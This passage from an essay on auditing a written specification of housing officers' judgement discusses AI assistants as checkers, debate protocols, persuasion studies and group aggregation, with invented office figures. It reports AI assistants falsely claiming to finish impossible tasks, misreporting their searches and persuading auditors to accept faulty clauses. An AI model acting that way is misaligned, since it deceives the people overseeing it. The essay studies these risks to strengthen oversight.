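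The usual argument for this uses a small improvement. An officer can't choose between a mother of two in a damp flat who applied late and a retired man who applied on time and struggles with stairs. If their claims were exactly equal, any small improvement to one should decide it. The auditor then edits the mother's file so that her application is two days less late. Most officers would agree that this slightly improves her case, but the officer may still be unable to choose. If so, the original claims were not equal, even though neither seemed better.

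Chang argues that further reflection can't settle such a choice, because the reasons don't determine an answer. People can still commit themselves to one of the considerations. The officer can commit to need, or to keeping faith with those who applied on time, and so become someone for whom that consideration counts more. She creates part of her values by choosing, rather than discovering them. Chang therefore wants AI systems designed so that people take part in genuinely hard choices, and she expects human values to develop through people's responses.

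The officer may just be uncertain. If she has only a vague idea of how the two claims compare, a difference of two days is too small to overcome her doubt, even if one claim really is stronger. It's hard to rule this out from her hesitation alone. The auditor can give her more facts and time, then ask again with a larger improvement to one claim. If she then chooses confidently and keeps to her choice, the difficulty was probably ignorance. If she is still undecided, the specification has no verdict to match, whichever explanation is right, and applicants still need an answer.

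If Chang is right, some clauses have to be decided and can't be verified. Calling clause 103 "confirmed" would then be a mistake even if every officer went on to follow it. Once the office adopts the clause, officers will presumably apply it, and their verdicts will agree with it for that reason. A high agreement rate the following year would show that officers comply with the clause, not that the model had described their earlier judgement correctly.

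The idea is also easy to abuse. If a clause performs badly in tests, its supplier could call it a hard choice and ask the office to pick a version. An auditor should accept that description only after collecting blind verdicts on suitable cases and finding that officers are undecided, or that their answers depend on things such as the order of presentation.

### What an auditor can do with such a clause

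The office can adopt the clause openly as a decision. Clause 103 then carries a note that the head of housing chose to put need first, with the date, her reasons, the alternative she rejected and when she will review the choice. This suits questions that come up often, where applicants would otherwise get different answers from different officers. But a written priority can outlast the reasons for it, and someone without the authority to set policy may end up doing so. The auditor should never make the decision herself, however obvious the answer seems.

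Alternatively, the office can leave the cases to people. The executor sends an officer the files on which clause 103 would change the verdict, with both households' details. Chang cites Aristotle's view that nobody can list in advance everything that might matter to such a decision, so some of it needs judgement in the particular case. If clause 103 decides 40 of the year's 600 late applications, an officer will see fewer than one a week. But officers may treat similar households differently, and each file takes time.

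Referring files to people also affects the audit's figures. If the executor sends 20 of 300 test files to an officer, the auditor should report both the agreement rate on the other 280 and the number of referrals. Otherwise a specification could achieve an excellent rate because the executor referred every difficult file.

The office can also state both readings. For clause 96, the first would be that the number of waivers already granted that day makes no difference, and the second that the standard rises after ten. The executor applies both and returns a verdict only when they agree. If they differ on just 25 of 600 files, the office knows that the dispute affects few applicants, and it can send those files to an officer while it decides between the readings. But this only postpones the choice. An executor told to "consider both readings" may also apply just one without reporting it, so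 the instructions should require a separate verdict for each.

These options work well in sequence. The auditor first states both readings, then counts the files on which they differ and reads some of those files with the officers. With clause 96, they would probably notice that two identical households could get different answers depending on who came earlier in the pile, and decide to remove the limit. The record should then show that the officers rejected clause 96 because they thought it unfair, and that the files supported either reading.

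## Using AI assistants to audit a specification

The officers can audit most of the 120 clauses without an AI system. For example, they can read clause 14, remember a patient who continued treatment at home, and object. An AI system is more useful when a text is too long to read carefully, as a 10,000-clause national benefits manual would be, or when a fault depends on several clauses that are pages apart.

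Some clauses are also easy to understand but have effects that nobody can foresee. An officer may accept clause 103, which lets a late household in greater need overtake a punctual one, for any single pair of households. An assistant (here, a language model that helps people check the specification) could write a program that replays the year's 600 late applications and shows her the resulting waiting list. If retired people living alone had dropped by 40 places on average, she might change her mind. (This figure and all the office's figures below are invented.)

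An assistant that can point out faults to an officer can also persuade her to dismiss a fault she has noticed.

### Searching for cases that break a clause

The simplest job for an assistant is to look for cases that the officers would decide differently from the specification. For clause 57, which treats a failed online form like lost post, the assistant gets the clause, related clauses, and the officers' reasons in the lost-post files. It then writes applications that clause 57 covers but that an officer might decide differently. In one, the form failed ten minutes before midnight on the closing date. In another, the website had been down since noon and a notice told people to come to the office. In a third, the applicant had locked herself out by mistyping her password.

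Suppose the assistant writes 400 applications. A program runs the executor on each and removes near-copies and any that another clause decides, which leaves 90. The assistant predicts the officers' verdicts on these, and the auditor picks the 20 that the assistant rates most likely to get a different verdict from the clause's. The auditor mixes in ten ordinary applications so that the officer doesn't learn to expect a problem in every file. The officer decides all 30 without seeing the clause or the predictions. If she disagrees with the clause on six, a second officer decides those six before anyone changes the clause, as with any other counterexample.

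The assistant's predictions affect only which cases the officer sees. A bad prediction may waste ten minutes, but it can't be evidence against the clause. A search that misses something is more dangerous. If the search never covers locked accounts, it will find no fault there, and the auditor may take that as a sign that the clause is sound.

The assistant may also misreport its own search. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites an OpenAI figure that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. The auditor should therefore ask for every case the assistant tried, and plant errors in some clauses to check whether the assistant finds cases that break them.

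### Arguing for and against a clause

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. Researchers proposed debate in 2018 for work too complex for people to check directly.

One assistant defends clause 57 by arguing that someone whose form failed did what the office asked before the closing date, just like someone whose letter went missing. The other replies that people don't know when a letter is lost, whereas the online form displays an error message. The officer can then consider the narrower question of whether officers excused lost post because the applicants had tried or because they couldn't have known their letters were lost.

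The second assistant then cites three of the 18 lost-post files. In each, the letter came back to the applicant before the closing date, the applicant did nothing, and the officer refused a waiver. If the first assistant can't find a counterexample, the officer will probably limit clause 57 to people who had no warning. She has read three files instead of 2,000, and she could check their facts herself.

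In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) work out when a judge can rely on this kind of narrowing. They model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question and is correct by definition. One debater, Alice, splits a claim into smaller claims and states which are true. A rule agreed beforehand determines the answer to the original claim from the answers to the smaller ones. The other debater, Bob, can either dispute one of the smaller claims or show that Alice's argument is too sensitive, meaning that it would fail if very few of her smaller claims were wrong. If he shows this, Alice loses. If he disputes a claim instead, they repeat the process on that claim, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

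Their example is about published papers, but the arithmetic also works for housing files. Alice claims that officers would agree with clause 57 on most of 99 invented cases, and she names 66 on which she says they would agree. If her claim is wrong, officers would agree on at most 49, so at least 17 of her 66 must be false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random and an officer decides it, the chance of exposing Alice is at least about 26%. If he picks ten different cases, the chance rises to at least about 96%. But if Alice names only 50 cases, a single false one would overturn her majority, and an officer might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the rules, Bob can point this out and win.

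For a simple count like this, the office could draw a random sample and do without the debaters. Debate saves more work when the smaller claims are themselves too large to check. Li and colleagues measure an argument's sensitivity by a number *ρ*, which is 4 for a claimed two-thirds majority. If Alice is wrong and Bob follows their method, each round of splitting keeps him on a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*, so after *d* rounds his chance of exposing her is at least

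$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d}}.$$

With three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so a few hundred repetitions would almost certainly expose her. Checking every claim at the bottom would mean judging about 970,000 (99³). Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement purely as a black box. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the amount of a debate's transcript the judge has to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

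Unlike oracles, however, real officers are sometimes inconsistent. An officer with 90% self-agreement would depart from her settled verdict 5.3% of the time. At that rate, there is a 42% chance that at least one of ten verdicts will wrongly contradict Alice even when all her claims are true. A second officer should therefore confirm any contradiction before Alice loses. The debaters also need to predict officers' verdicts well, because an honest assistant that predicts them badly could lose while defending a sound clause. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an earlier theoretical paper, assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately on any question.

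Repeating a question reduces random mistakes but not systematic ones. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers a judge who is wrong on at most a share *ε* of questions, where nobody knows which. He lets Bob overrule up to that share of the judge's answers. Alice can then win only if her argument holds whichever answers Bob overrules, so it can't depend on a small group of answers that might all be wrong.

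Irving says it is difficult to decide which questions the share refers to. Suppose the office allows for errors on 2% of its 600 yearly late applications, or 12 files, and only ten of the 600 involve a failed online form. Bob can then overrule every verdict on failed forms, so Alice can never defend clause 57, however good it is. If the office instead applies the 2% to failed forms alone, it assumes that officers are almost always right about a kind of case they have never decided. Irving also warns that debaters could learn to steer towards strange questions on which people are often wrong.

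Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how anyone could measure *ε* when many questions have no known answer to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers, if the distribution of questions is known. He also suggested raising *ε* until the debates stop producing useful results and then lowering it a little, though he admitted this option wasn't amazing. The housing office can measure *ε* more easily than most, because its standard is the officers' own settled verdicts. For a sample of questions, it can compare those verdicts with the quick answers officers give during debates.

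### When the dispute is about values

According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), for debate to work, truthful arguments should have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. Researchers can test this on questions of fact. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged debates about COVID-19 claims were 70.1% accurate, and language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), whose title is its main result, also used questions with correct answers.

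Clause 103 has no answer key, but a debate between two assistants can still settle many factual claims about it. If one argues that putting need first hardly delays punctual households, replaying the year's applications will show whether that's true. If the other argues that officers have never accepted such a priority, the first can point to blind verdicts in which they did. Once the facts are settled, the officer still has to say how much applying on time should count.

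In the model used by Li and colleagues, the answer of the person whose judgement is being specified would be correct by definition. That suits an audit, which tests whether the specification matches her judgement. But the model also assumes that her answer exists before the debate and doesn't depend on how the debaters argue. When the dispute is about values, the debate may create her answer, even if it seems to have existed beforehand.

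The auditor can check for this as they would with written arguments, by repeating the debate some weeks later in the opposite order and with different assistants. If the officer's verdicts change, neither debate has revealed a settled view.

### Dividing a text that nobody can read whole

Christiano suggested that the text in his scheme for learning the prior could be as large as a library. Nobody could read it all, so a model would produce any part on request. Each part would be related to slightly simpler parts until one was simple enough for a person to read. Two models could also debate what the text implied about a case, each quoting only a few passages.

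People could audit a benefits manual of 10,000 clauses in a similar way. An assistant groups the clauses in tens and summarises each group, then does the same with the summaries until one remains. In each check, a reviewer compares one summary with the ten items it covers. One reviewer might see clause 14 and nine other clauses about illness under the summary "The office excuses people whom illness kept from applying." She could notice that clause 14 covers only people who stayed in hospital. The manual would need 1,111 checks, which 28 people could complete by doing about 40 each.

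Christiano later became less optimistic about very large texts. In comments under his proposal, he reasoned that a neural network would make better predictions than the text unless the text contained whatever the network learns from the same data. He therefore expected the text to be about as large as the network and to look a lot like its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Making such a text usable for people seemed really hard to him, and he thought it might only restate the original problem. He decided to focus first on the case in which a person has plenty of time to study the whole text. This worry matters less to an office that would accept somewhat worse predictions for rules it can read.

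Local checks can also miss problems that come from combinations of parts, even in a short text. Take three more invented clauses:

- Clause 22. Decide every hardship application within ten working days of receiving it.
- Clause 61. Give applicants seven working days to send missing medical proof.
- Clause 98. Give the medical adviser five working days to review the proof after it arrives.

Any two of these three clauses can be followed together, but all three can't be if the applicant uses all seven days, because the adviser then has only three left. Three reviewers who each read one clause would miss the conflict, and so would a program that compares clauses in pairs. The 120 clauses form 280,840 groups of three, too many for officers to read. An assistant could collect all the clauses that set time limits, and a program could then look for combinations that are impossible to meet.

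Local checks also reveal little about whether the whole document is right. If each of the 120 clauses has a 99% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. If every error has the same cause, so that the clauses are either all right or all wrong, the chance is 99%. Checking clauses one at a time can't show which case is closer to the truth. Running the executor on complete files usefully complements these checks because it applies all the clauses at once.

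### How often AI checkers are wrong

*Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) tests written descriptions of old programs against the programs' code. A language model first reads the code and writes questions with answers, such as what discount an order of exactly 1,000 receives. In a second call, a model answers the questions using only the description, and in a third, a model compares the two sets of answers. The description has an error if it gives a 20% discount where the code gives 15%, and a gap if it doesn't mention the discount. A model then corrects the description, and the process repeats with new questions.

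After seven rounds on 15 programs, agreement on 911 questions that the correcting model never saw had risen from 59% to 89%. An expert checked samples of the work against the code:

| What the expert checked | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answers taken from the code | 119 of 120 | 99% |
| Verdicts on the first version of the descriptions | 93 of 120 | 78% |
| Verdicts on the final version | 109 of 120 | 91% |
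| Edits to the descriptions | 25 of 30 | 83% |

The other five edits introduced false claims. The expert could also see assessments that an AI system had prepared, so the checks weren't fully independent.

Repeated correction can stall because edits also break things. In the last round, 21 answers became right and 21 became wrong. If each round repairs a share *π* of the faulty items and breaks a share *r* of the sound ones, the share of sound items settles at

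$$\frac{\pi}{\pi+r}.$$

If an assistant repaired 40% of the housing specification's faulty clauses in each round and broke 3% of the sound ones, the share of sound clauses would level off at about 93%. About eight of the 120 clauses would still be wrong, however many rounds the office ran. Officers should therefore check each edit, including edits to clauses that nobody had complained about.

A specification of software is easier to audit because it can be compared with the code. Anyone who doubts an answer can read the code or run it, and the same input will normally give the same result. The code also determines what happens in situations no user has met. The officers' judgement has no such record. The office can't ask an officer 911 questions after every edit, her answers may vary, and she may have no view on failed forms until someone asks.

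Software experts disagreed about which behaviour a description of a program needs to cover, even with the code available. The code shows what the program does, but not which parts matter to the people who will replace it. A panel of five reviewed 24 faults that the method had reported. A majority confirmed 15 and rejected seven, and the panel tied on two. The reviewers were unanimous on six of the seven faults about data and the content of rules, but divided on those about screens and navigation.

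*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models check a document against a written requirement. The researchers collected 2,458 cases in which people had recorded whether a research report or the log of a coding task met one requirement. The best scores were 94.7% for research reports (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 89.4% for coding logs (GPT-5.4), with equal weight given to accuracy on met and unmet requirements. The best models were about as accurate as the human annotators, who scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels.

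The models typically erred by accepting partial evidence as full compliance or by adding conditions that weren't in the requirement. An assistant checking clause 14 might likewise accept a letter that proves a hospital stay but gives no discharge date, or demand a doctor's signature that the clause doesn't mention. On coding logs, every model tested was also less accurate when a question covered four or five requirements, often by ten points or more. An office should therefore have its assistant check one clause at a time, at least for long files.

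These scores may be too high for clauses about hardship. Peng and colleagues removed requirements that depended on personal preference or that nobody could verify (about 6% of the original set), and "serious hardship" resembles those requirements.

### Assistants that share the writer's blind spots

If the office uses the same model to write and check the specification, the check will probably miss many mistakes. The model that wrote the specification took the files to mean "30 days from leaving hospital", but officers were counting from the end of treatment. A second copy has the same training and may interpret the files the same way. It could then confidently confirm clause 14 without independent evidence.

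Asking the same model several times won't fix this. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit of repeated voting came from the first three to five votes, because voting can't remove errors that a model makes consistently.

A model from another developer is a better choice, but it isn't fully independent. When Peng and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the models' errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. The researchers call this surprisingly low. It is still several times higher than chance would produce, if overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made. Two models that each err independently on a share *e* of cases would overlap by

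$$\frac{e^2}{2e-e^2}=\frac{e}{2-e}.$$

The three models erred on roughly 7% of the research cases and 13% of the coding cases, so if their errors were independent, the overlaps would be only about 4% and 7%.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems' work may be more correlated than people's, because the systems share weights, data and training methods. They add that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. An auditor who treats three assistants' approvals of a clause as independent could therefore be far too confident in it.

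They also warn that optimising work for people's approval leaves behind the errors people are least likely to notice. This can happen without intent to deceive. For example, a specification might have ten obvious faults, which officers catch 90% of the time, and ten subtle ones, which they catch 20% of the time. After one review and correction, about one obvious fault and eight subtle ones remain. The officers caught 55% of the faults in the first review but would catch only about 28% of the remaining faults in a second. The document looks better after each review partly because the faults that remain are hard to see.

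### Influence on the officers

An assistant may also persuade officers to accept a bad clause. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the topics and could win cash bonuses, shifted views by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. AI systems shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

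Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

The AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about an issue, but it fell only from 7.0 points to 5.4. Housing officers' knowledge of their subject may therefore give them only limited protection against a persuasive assistant. The conversations were about public policy, so the figures don't predict how many officers would accept a faulty clause, but they show that an assistant can be very persuasive when it is instructed to win rather than to be accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the influence of misaligned AI systems on human auditors as one of the dangers.

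The office could limit the length and speed of an assistant's messages, but the assistant would still have a lot of influence, about as much as a well-prepared debater. The limits could also cut details that officers need. For factual disputes, it would be better for the assistant to name the relevant files and let officers read them before any argument.

### Safeguards and their limits

Officers should give their verdicts before the assistant helps them, so that the office can see what the assistant changed. Most officers can decide an invented case about a failed form without first hearing arguments for clause 57. They should also rate their agreement with a clause before debating it. But an officer may stick to her first answer out of pride, even when the assistant has found a real mistake. An assistant can also influence the outcome through the cases it selects. Twenty sympathetic cases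 of late households could lead officers to add exceptions they wouldn't have added after seeing a random sample. The auditor should therefore choose some cases without the assistant.

Having one assistant defend a clause and another attack it makes it harder for one-sided arguments to go unanswered. The two should come from different developers, since copies of one model might both overlook the same objection. They may still differ in skill, so the auditor should sometimes repeat a debate with the sides reversed and a different officer. If the same assistant keeps winning whichever side it takes, officers are probably responding to its skill. An assistant that must attack a sound clause may also produce a plausible but worthless objection.

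The most direct way to find out whether an AI assistant's help improves an audit is to assign that help at random. No published trial appears to have done this with people auditing a specification of their own judgement. Seven officers are too few to split into two useful groups, but the office can give each officer help with a random half of the clauses and none with the rest. It can then compare how many planted errors officers catch, and how many sound clauses they wrongly reject, with and without help.

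The comparison needs many readings. Seven officers checking for 20 planted errors have 140 chances to catch an error, 70 with help and 70 without. If they catch 60% with help and 44% without, the 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points. The real margin is wider, because several officers read the same errors. Officers may also use a trick they learned from the assistant on the clauses they check alone, which would make the help look less useful than it is.

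A trial of this kind can measure accuracy only where the right answer is known. If officers endorse 70% of the clauses that rank values when they have the assistant's help and 40% when they don't, the office learns that the assistant changes their answers. To find out which answers the officers stand by, it would still have to ask them again later, without the assistant.

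## Auditing for a group and deciding whether to accept

The seven housing officers have mostly decided different files so far, so each test compared the specification with one officer. When all seven decide the same file they may disagree, and any verdict the specification gives will then contradict somebody. The office still has to choose which clauses to use, and a single agreement rate is a poor basis for that choice. (All the office's figures below are invented.)

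### How much agreement a divided group allows

Suppose that a group of overseers splits 95 to 5 on half the cases and 60 to 40 on the rest. A specification that always sides with the majority matches 95% of verdicts on the first half and 60% on the second, or 77.5% overall. No other fixed set of verdicts can do better, because siding with a minority always lowers the match on that case. If $p_j$ is the share of overseers who would waive the deadline in case *j*, the limit over *J* cases is

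$$A_{\max}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max(p_j,\,1-p_j).$$

"Fixed" means that a file gets the same verdict whichever officer opens it. A specification that varied with the officer on duty could match more verdicts, but applicants would rightly object to it.

A score below the limit is hard to interpret because different kinds of error can produce it. A specification might score 73% because it contradicts the 95% majority on one in ten of the easy cases, which would alarm nearly everyone. It might also score 73% because it sides with the 40% minority on just under half of the contested cases, which most people would find much easier to forgive.

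Even a score of 77.5% doesn't show whether the same overseers are always outvoted. If different people make up the 40% minority in each contested case, the specification matches every overseer on about 77.5% of cases. If the same people are in that minority every time, and the 5% dissent on the other cases is spread evenly, the specification matches the majority on 97.5% of cases and the minority on 47.5%.

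To estimate the limit, the auditor needs several verdicts on each case. With one verdict per case, some set of answers matches every verdict, so the limit appears to be 100%. Three verdicts per case still give too high an estimate. If the whole population divides 60 to 40 on a case, the larger side among three random people averages 76%, which is above the true 60%.

The office therefore has all seven officers decide the same 60 new files. They are unanimous on 35 and split 6–1 on 13, 5–2 on 2 and 4–3 on 10. Majority verdicts would match 373 of the 420 individual verdicts, or 89%. If these files resemble the 300 in the earlier test, the 88% agreement rate in that test was close to the highest any text could reach.

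Slips explain some of the splits. If officers give the same verdict on 90% of files when asked twice, each verdict has a 5.3% chance of being a slip. Seven officers who agreed on reflection would then split 6–1 on about 27% of files, but 4–3 on only 0.4%. The ten 4–3 files therefore almost certainly involve either real disagreement or officers with no settled view, and asking the officers again would help to tell which.

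The shared files also cast doubt on an earlier result. When officers reviewed their mismatches with the specification, they attributed 12 to faults in the specification. Each of those judgements came from one officer, and a colleague might have agreed with the specification instead.

### Reporting who loses

With seven overseers, the auditor can report an agreement rate for each. Suppose the same three officers are outvoted on all ten 4–3 files, and the other dissents are spread evenly. A specification that follows the majority matches each of the other four officers on about 96% of the files and each of these three on about 79%. The three may share a principle that the specification leaves out.

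A specification for thousands of people needs larger groups, and the auditor should choose them before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing people will find a group that the specification seems to serve badly just by chance. People who share a view may have no age, sex or district in common. In that case, the auditor can group them by their verdicts on half the cases and use the other half to check whether the specification serves the groups equally well.

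### Finding a statement for each camp

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained a language model to write a single consensus statement for a small group. A housing model with the same aim might replace clause 103 with "Give proper weight to both need and punctuality." All seven officers could endorse that wording, but it wouldn't settle how to decide any file.

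Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, instead produce a short list of statements that may contradict each other, which they call a slate. Their standard for a good slate, balanced justified representation, starts by matching *n* people to *k* statements in groups of nearly equal size. Let $u_i(\alpha)$ be how well statement *α* captures person *i*'s view, and let *ω*(*i*) be the statement matched to that person. The slate passes if some such matching leaves no group *S*, statement *α* and level *θ* for which

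$$|S|\ge \frac{n}{k},\qquad u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta \ \text{ and }\ u_i(\omega(i))<\theta\ \text{ for every } i\in S.$$

In other words, for any group large enough to deserve a statement, there must be no statement that all its members rate at or above some level while rating their assigned statements below it. The choice of *k* matters a great deal in a small office. With seven officers and two statements, a group needs at least 3.5 members to deserve a statement, so the three who oppose clause 103 could get nothing. With three statements, a group of three is large enough.

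To choose five statements for 100 people, a language model first searches for a statement that 20 of them would rate as highly as possible. A program assigns it to the 20 people who should like it best, removes them from the pool, and repeats the search with the remaining 80. Fish and colleagues prove that the slate meets their standard if the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls the method the only one so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. The guarantee depends on how accurate the model's answers are, so the team also tested the method on people.

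In August 2024, 100 US residents described their views on abortion and GPT-4o helped to turn these into five statements. Three clearly favoured legal abortion, one opposed it, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people then rated these statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") for how well they captured their own views. They also rated five statements that GPT-4o had written in one go from the same responses. For each slate, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement:

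| | Slate from the full procedure | Slate from a single request |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People captured "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People captured less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a complaint, using the other slate's statements | 5 | 9 |

The fresh sample is a strength because the statements couldn't have been fitted to those people's words. But the researchers matched people to statements after seeing their ratings, choosing the matching with the highest average rating. If someone rated statements at random, with a 30% chance of giving each one "excellently" or better, they would have an 83% chance of giving at least one of five statements that rating. The equal group sizes limit this effect, and the average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74, so people weren't approving everything. The single-request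 slate had the same advantage, so the six-point gap between the slates is more informative than the 84%, though a gap of that size among 100 people could be chance.

The last row of the table is also only partly reassuring. A complaint counts as a violation if 20 people share it, and no complaint about either slate came close to that number. But the standard covers every possible statement, and the researchers could test only the statements people had rated.

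The trial measured whether people recognised their views but didn't ask them to decide cases. The closest thing to a blind test came earlier, when GPT-4o predicted how the first 100 people had rated statements, without seeing those ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, and it correctly ordered 86.7% of pairs with different ratings. But the statements were general, and two people who choose the same statement about hardship may still disagree about a particular woman's file. The housing office could test this by having the executor apply each officer's chosen statement to 20 files and comparing the results with that officer's blind verdicts.

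Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extended the method in a follow-up, also called *Generative Social Choice*. The new version limits the total length of the slate, and its guarantee weakens as the model's errors grow, whereas the original guarantee assumed no errors. Length matters because readers may take it as a sign of how common a view is. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, two statements of equal length give a misleading picture, so the new standard gives the nine about 90% of the space. On four test sets drawn from drug reviews and an online deliberation, the method beat four simpler ones on both satisfaction and proportionality. The reviews and comments show what people thought about a topic, but they include no new verdicts to check a specification against.

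A slate can show the head of housing what the two camps believe, with the minority's position in words the minority accepts. It can't be used to settle clause 103, because a late applicant either gets a waiver or doesn't. For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on each other's statements alongside the slate, and adopting the slate only if none of those statements reveals a violation. An office could adapt this by letting any officer propose a rival clause before the vote.

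### Asking whether the losers accept the result

People may accept a rule they disagree with if they think the group chose it fairly. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested Moral Graph Elicitation, a procedure meant to win this kind of acceptance. They tested it on 500 Americans chosen to reflect the country's age, sex and politics.

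Each participant chose one of three questions that a chatbot might receive, such as a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what a good answer should take into account and wrote a "values card" listing what the person attends to in such a choice and considers important for its own sake. For example, a card might have an adviser look for people in the girl's life with more experience. Participants could edit their cards until they were satisfied.

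GPT-4 then wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. The program drew an arrow between the two cards where a majority agreed. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The team used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, to find the top values. A value scores well if people judge it wiser than others, especially if those others also score well.

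Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. The team also showed participants their own card in the graph, beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said its position was fair. The paper's summary describes this as finding the whole graph fair, but the question covered only the position of the participant's own card. Someone could think her card was placed fairly and still object to what the graph recommends to parents.

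Both figures measure satisfaction. Klingefjord and colleagues had no human decisions on cases to compare with verdicts based on the graph, and they had not yet trained a model on it. They acknowledge that full legitimacy would also depend on what people think of how models trained on the graph behave.

The arrows are also less well supported than the word "wiser" suggests, because GPT-4 wrote every story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. The researchers list the model's influence on participants as an open problem. A simple control would be to write a story for the reverse change as well. If people also found that change wise, the storytelling would explain more of their answers than the values did.

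The ranking method affects which value ranks first. In the abortion scenario, the team treated women who had considered an abortion as experts, and a model found 60 conversations with such participants. Their most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of those conversations, or about 13. As more participants voted, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take the rise as some evidence that the process surfaces expertise. An outsider could reasonably object that 13 conversations are few and that the choice of PageRank needs separate justification.

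Participants judged cards from other scenarios wise for their own scenario 38.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as cards written for it (38.2%). This may show that the cards carry over to new situations, as the team believes, or that they are too general to distinguish advice on abortion from advice on homework.

The team left a conflict out of the graph when no further value could reconcile the two sides, which happened about 4% of the time. That is sensible for a graph of shared values, but the housing office can't leave out such conflicts, and clause 103 is one of them.

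If the office wants outvoted officers to consent to the result, it should ask all seven before the vote, when nobody knows who will lose. They might agree that a majority can decide whether need or punctuality comes first. The three who lose would then have accepted clause 103 as office policy, even though it doesn't describe how they judge. Officers who accept losing one vote may still object to losing ten in a row, so the office should ask again if the same people keep losing.

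### Simulated participants

Votes and interviews take time, and AI systems face far more questions about values than any group could meet to discuss. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed simulated deliberation, in which language models stand in for a group of people discussing such a question. He described it in "A proposal for importing society's values", published on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in March 2023.

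Some of Leike's examples were already everyday matters, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke or how it should answer a question about abortion. Others, such as which drugs are safe to approve, lay in the future. He presented the proposal as a personal idea for discussion, and said that people could build it in the medium term and that it would greatly improve on the status quo. In the subtitle, he calls it a step towards "coherent extrapolated volition", an older idea about what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

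A housing version might use records of the seven officers discussing 50 files to write out the discussion they would probably have about a 51st. That could help find objections, even if the predictions were sometimes wrong. Using it in place of the officers would require much better evidence. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) similarly argues that replacing individual survey respondents with simulated ones requires stronger evidence than more modest uses do, and that success on one measure should not be assumed to carry over to another.

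A correct total can hide many wrong individual predictions. Suppose the officers split 4–3 on clause 103 and the simulation also predicts 4–3, but only one of the three predicted dissenters really dissents. The total is right, but the predictions for four of the seven officers are wrong. To find out what the objections were, the office would then go to two officers who didn't dissent.

Even a perfect simulation couldn't consent on the officers' behalf, because only they can refuse, attach conditions or change their minds. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), adequate deliberation in the tradition of Jürgen Habermas and James Fishkin requires participants to have relevant information, get a roughly equal hearing and aim at the common good, and others must be able to trace the outcome to the discussion. A simulation could supply the information and divide speaking time equally. It could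 also produce a transcript, but the real officers would have taken no part in the discussion it recorded.

A defender could reply that people often let others decide for them. Residents accept rules from councillors they have never met, and the officers could likewise vote to let a simulated panel settle minor questions of wording. That seems fair as long as they can see the panel's decisions, overrule them and end the arrangement. The panel would act as the officers' delegate, with its authority coming from their vote. Leike's comparison with the status quo is also somewhat persuasive. If a few employees would otherwise choose a chatbot's values, a good simulation of the public might bring the result closer to what the public wants, although the public would have consented to neither method.

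### What AI developers publish

The largest real specifications of this general kind govern chatbots. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes one way OpenAI uses such a specification in training. The company writes down the values and behaviour it wants, collects prompts from moral grey areas, and asks a reasoning model to think hard about them while referring to the specification. A mistake in the specification can therefore affect how the finished model behaves.

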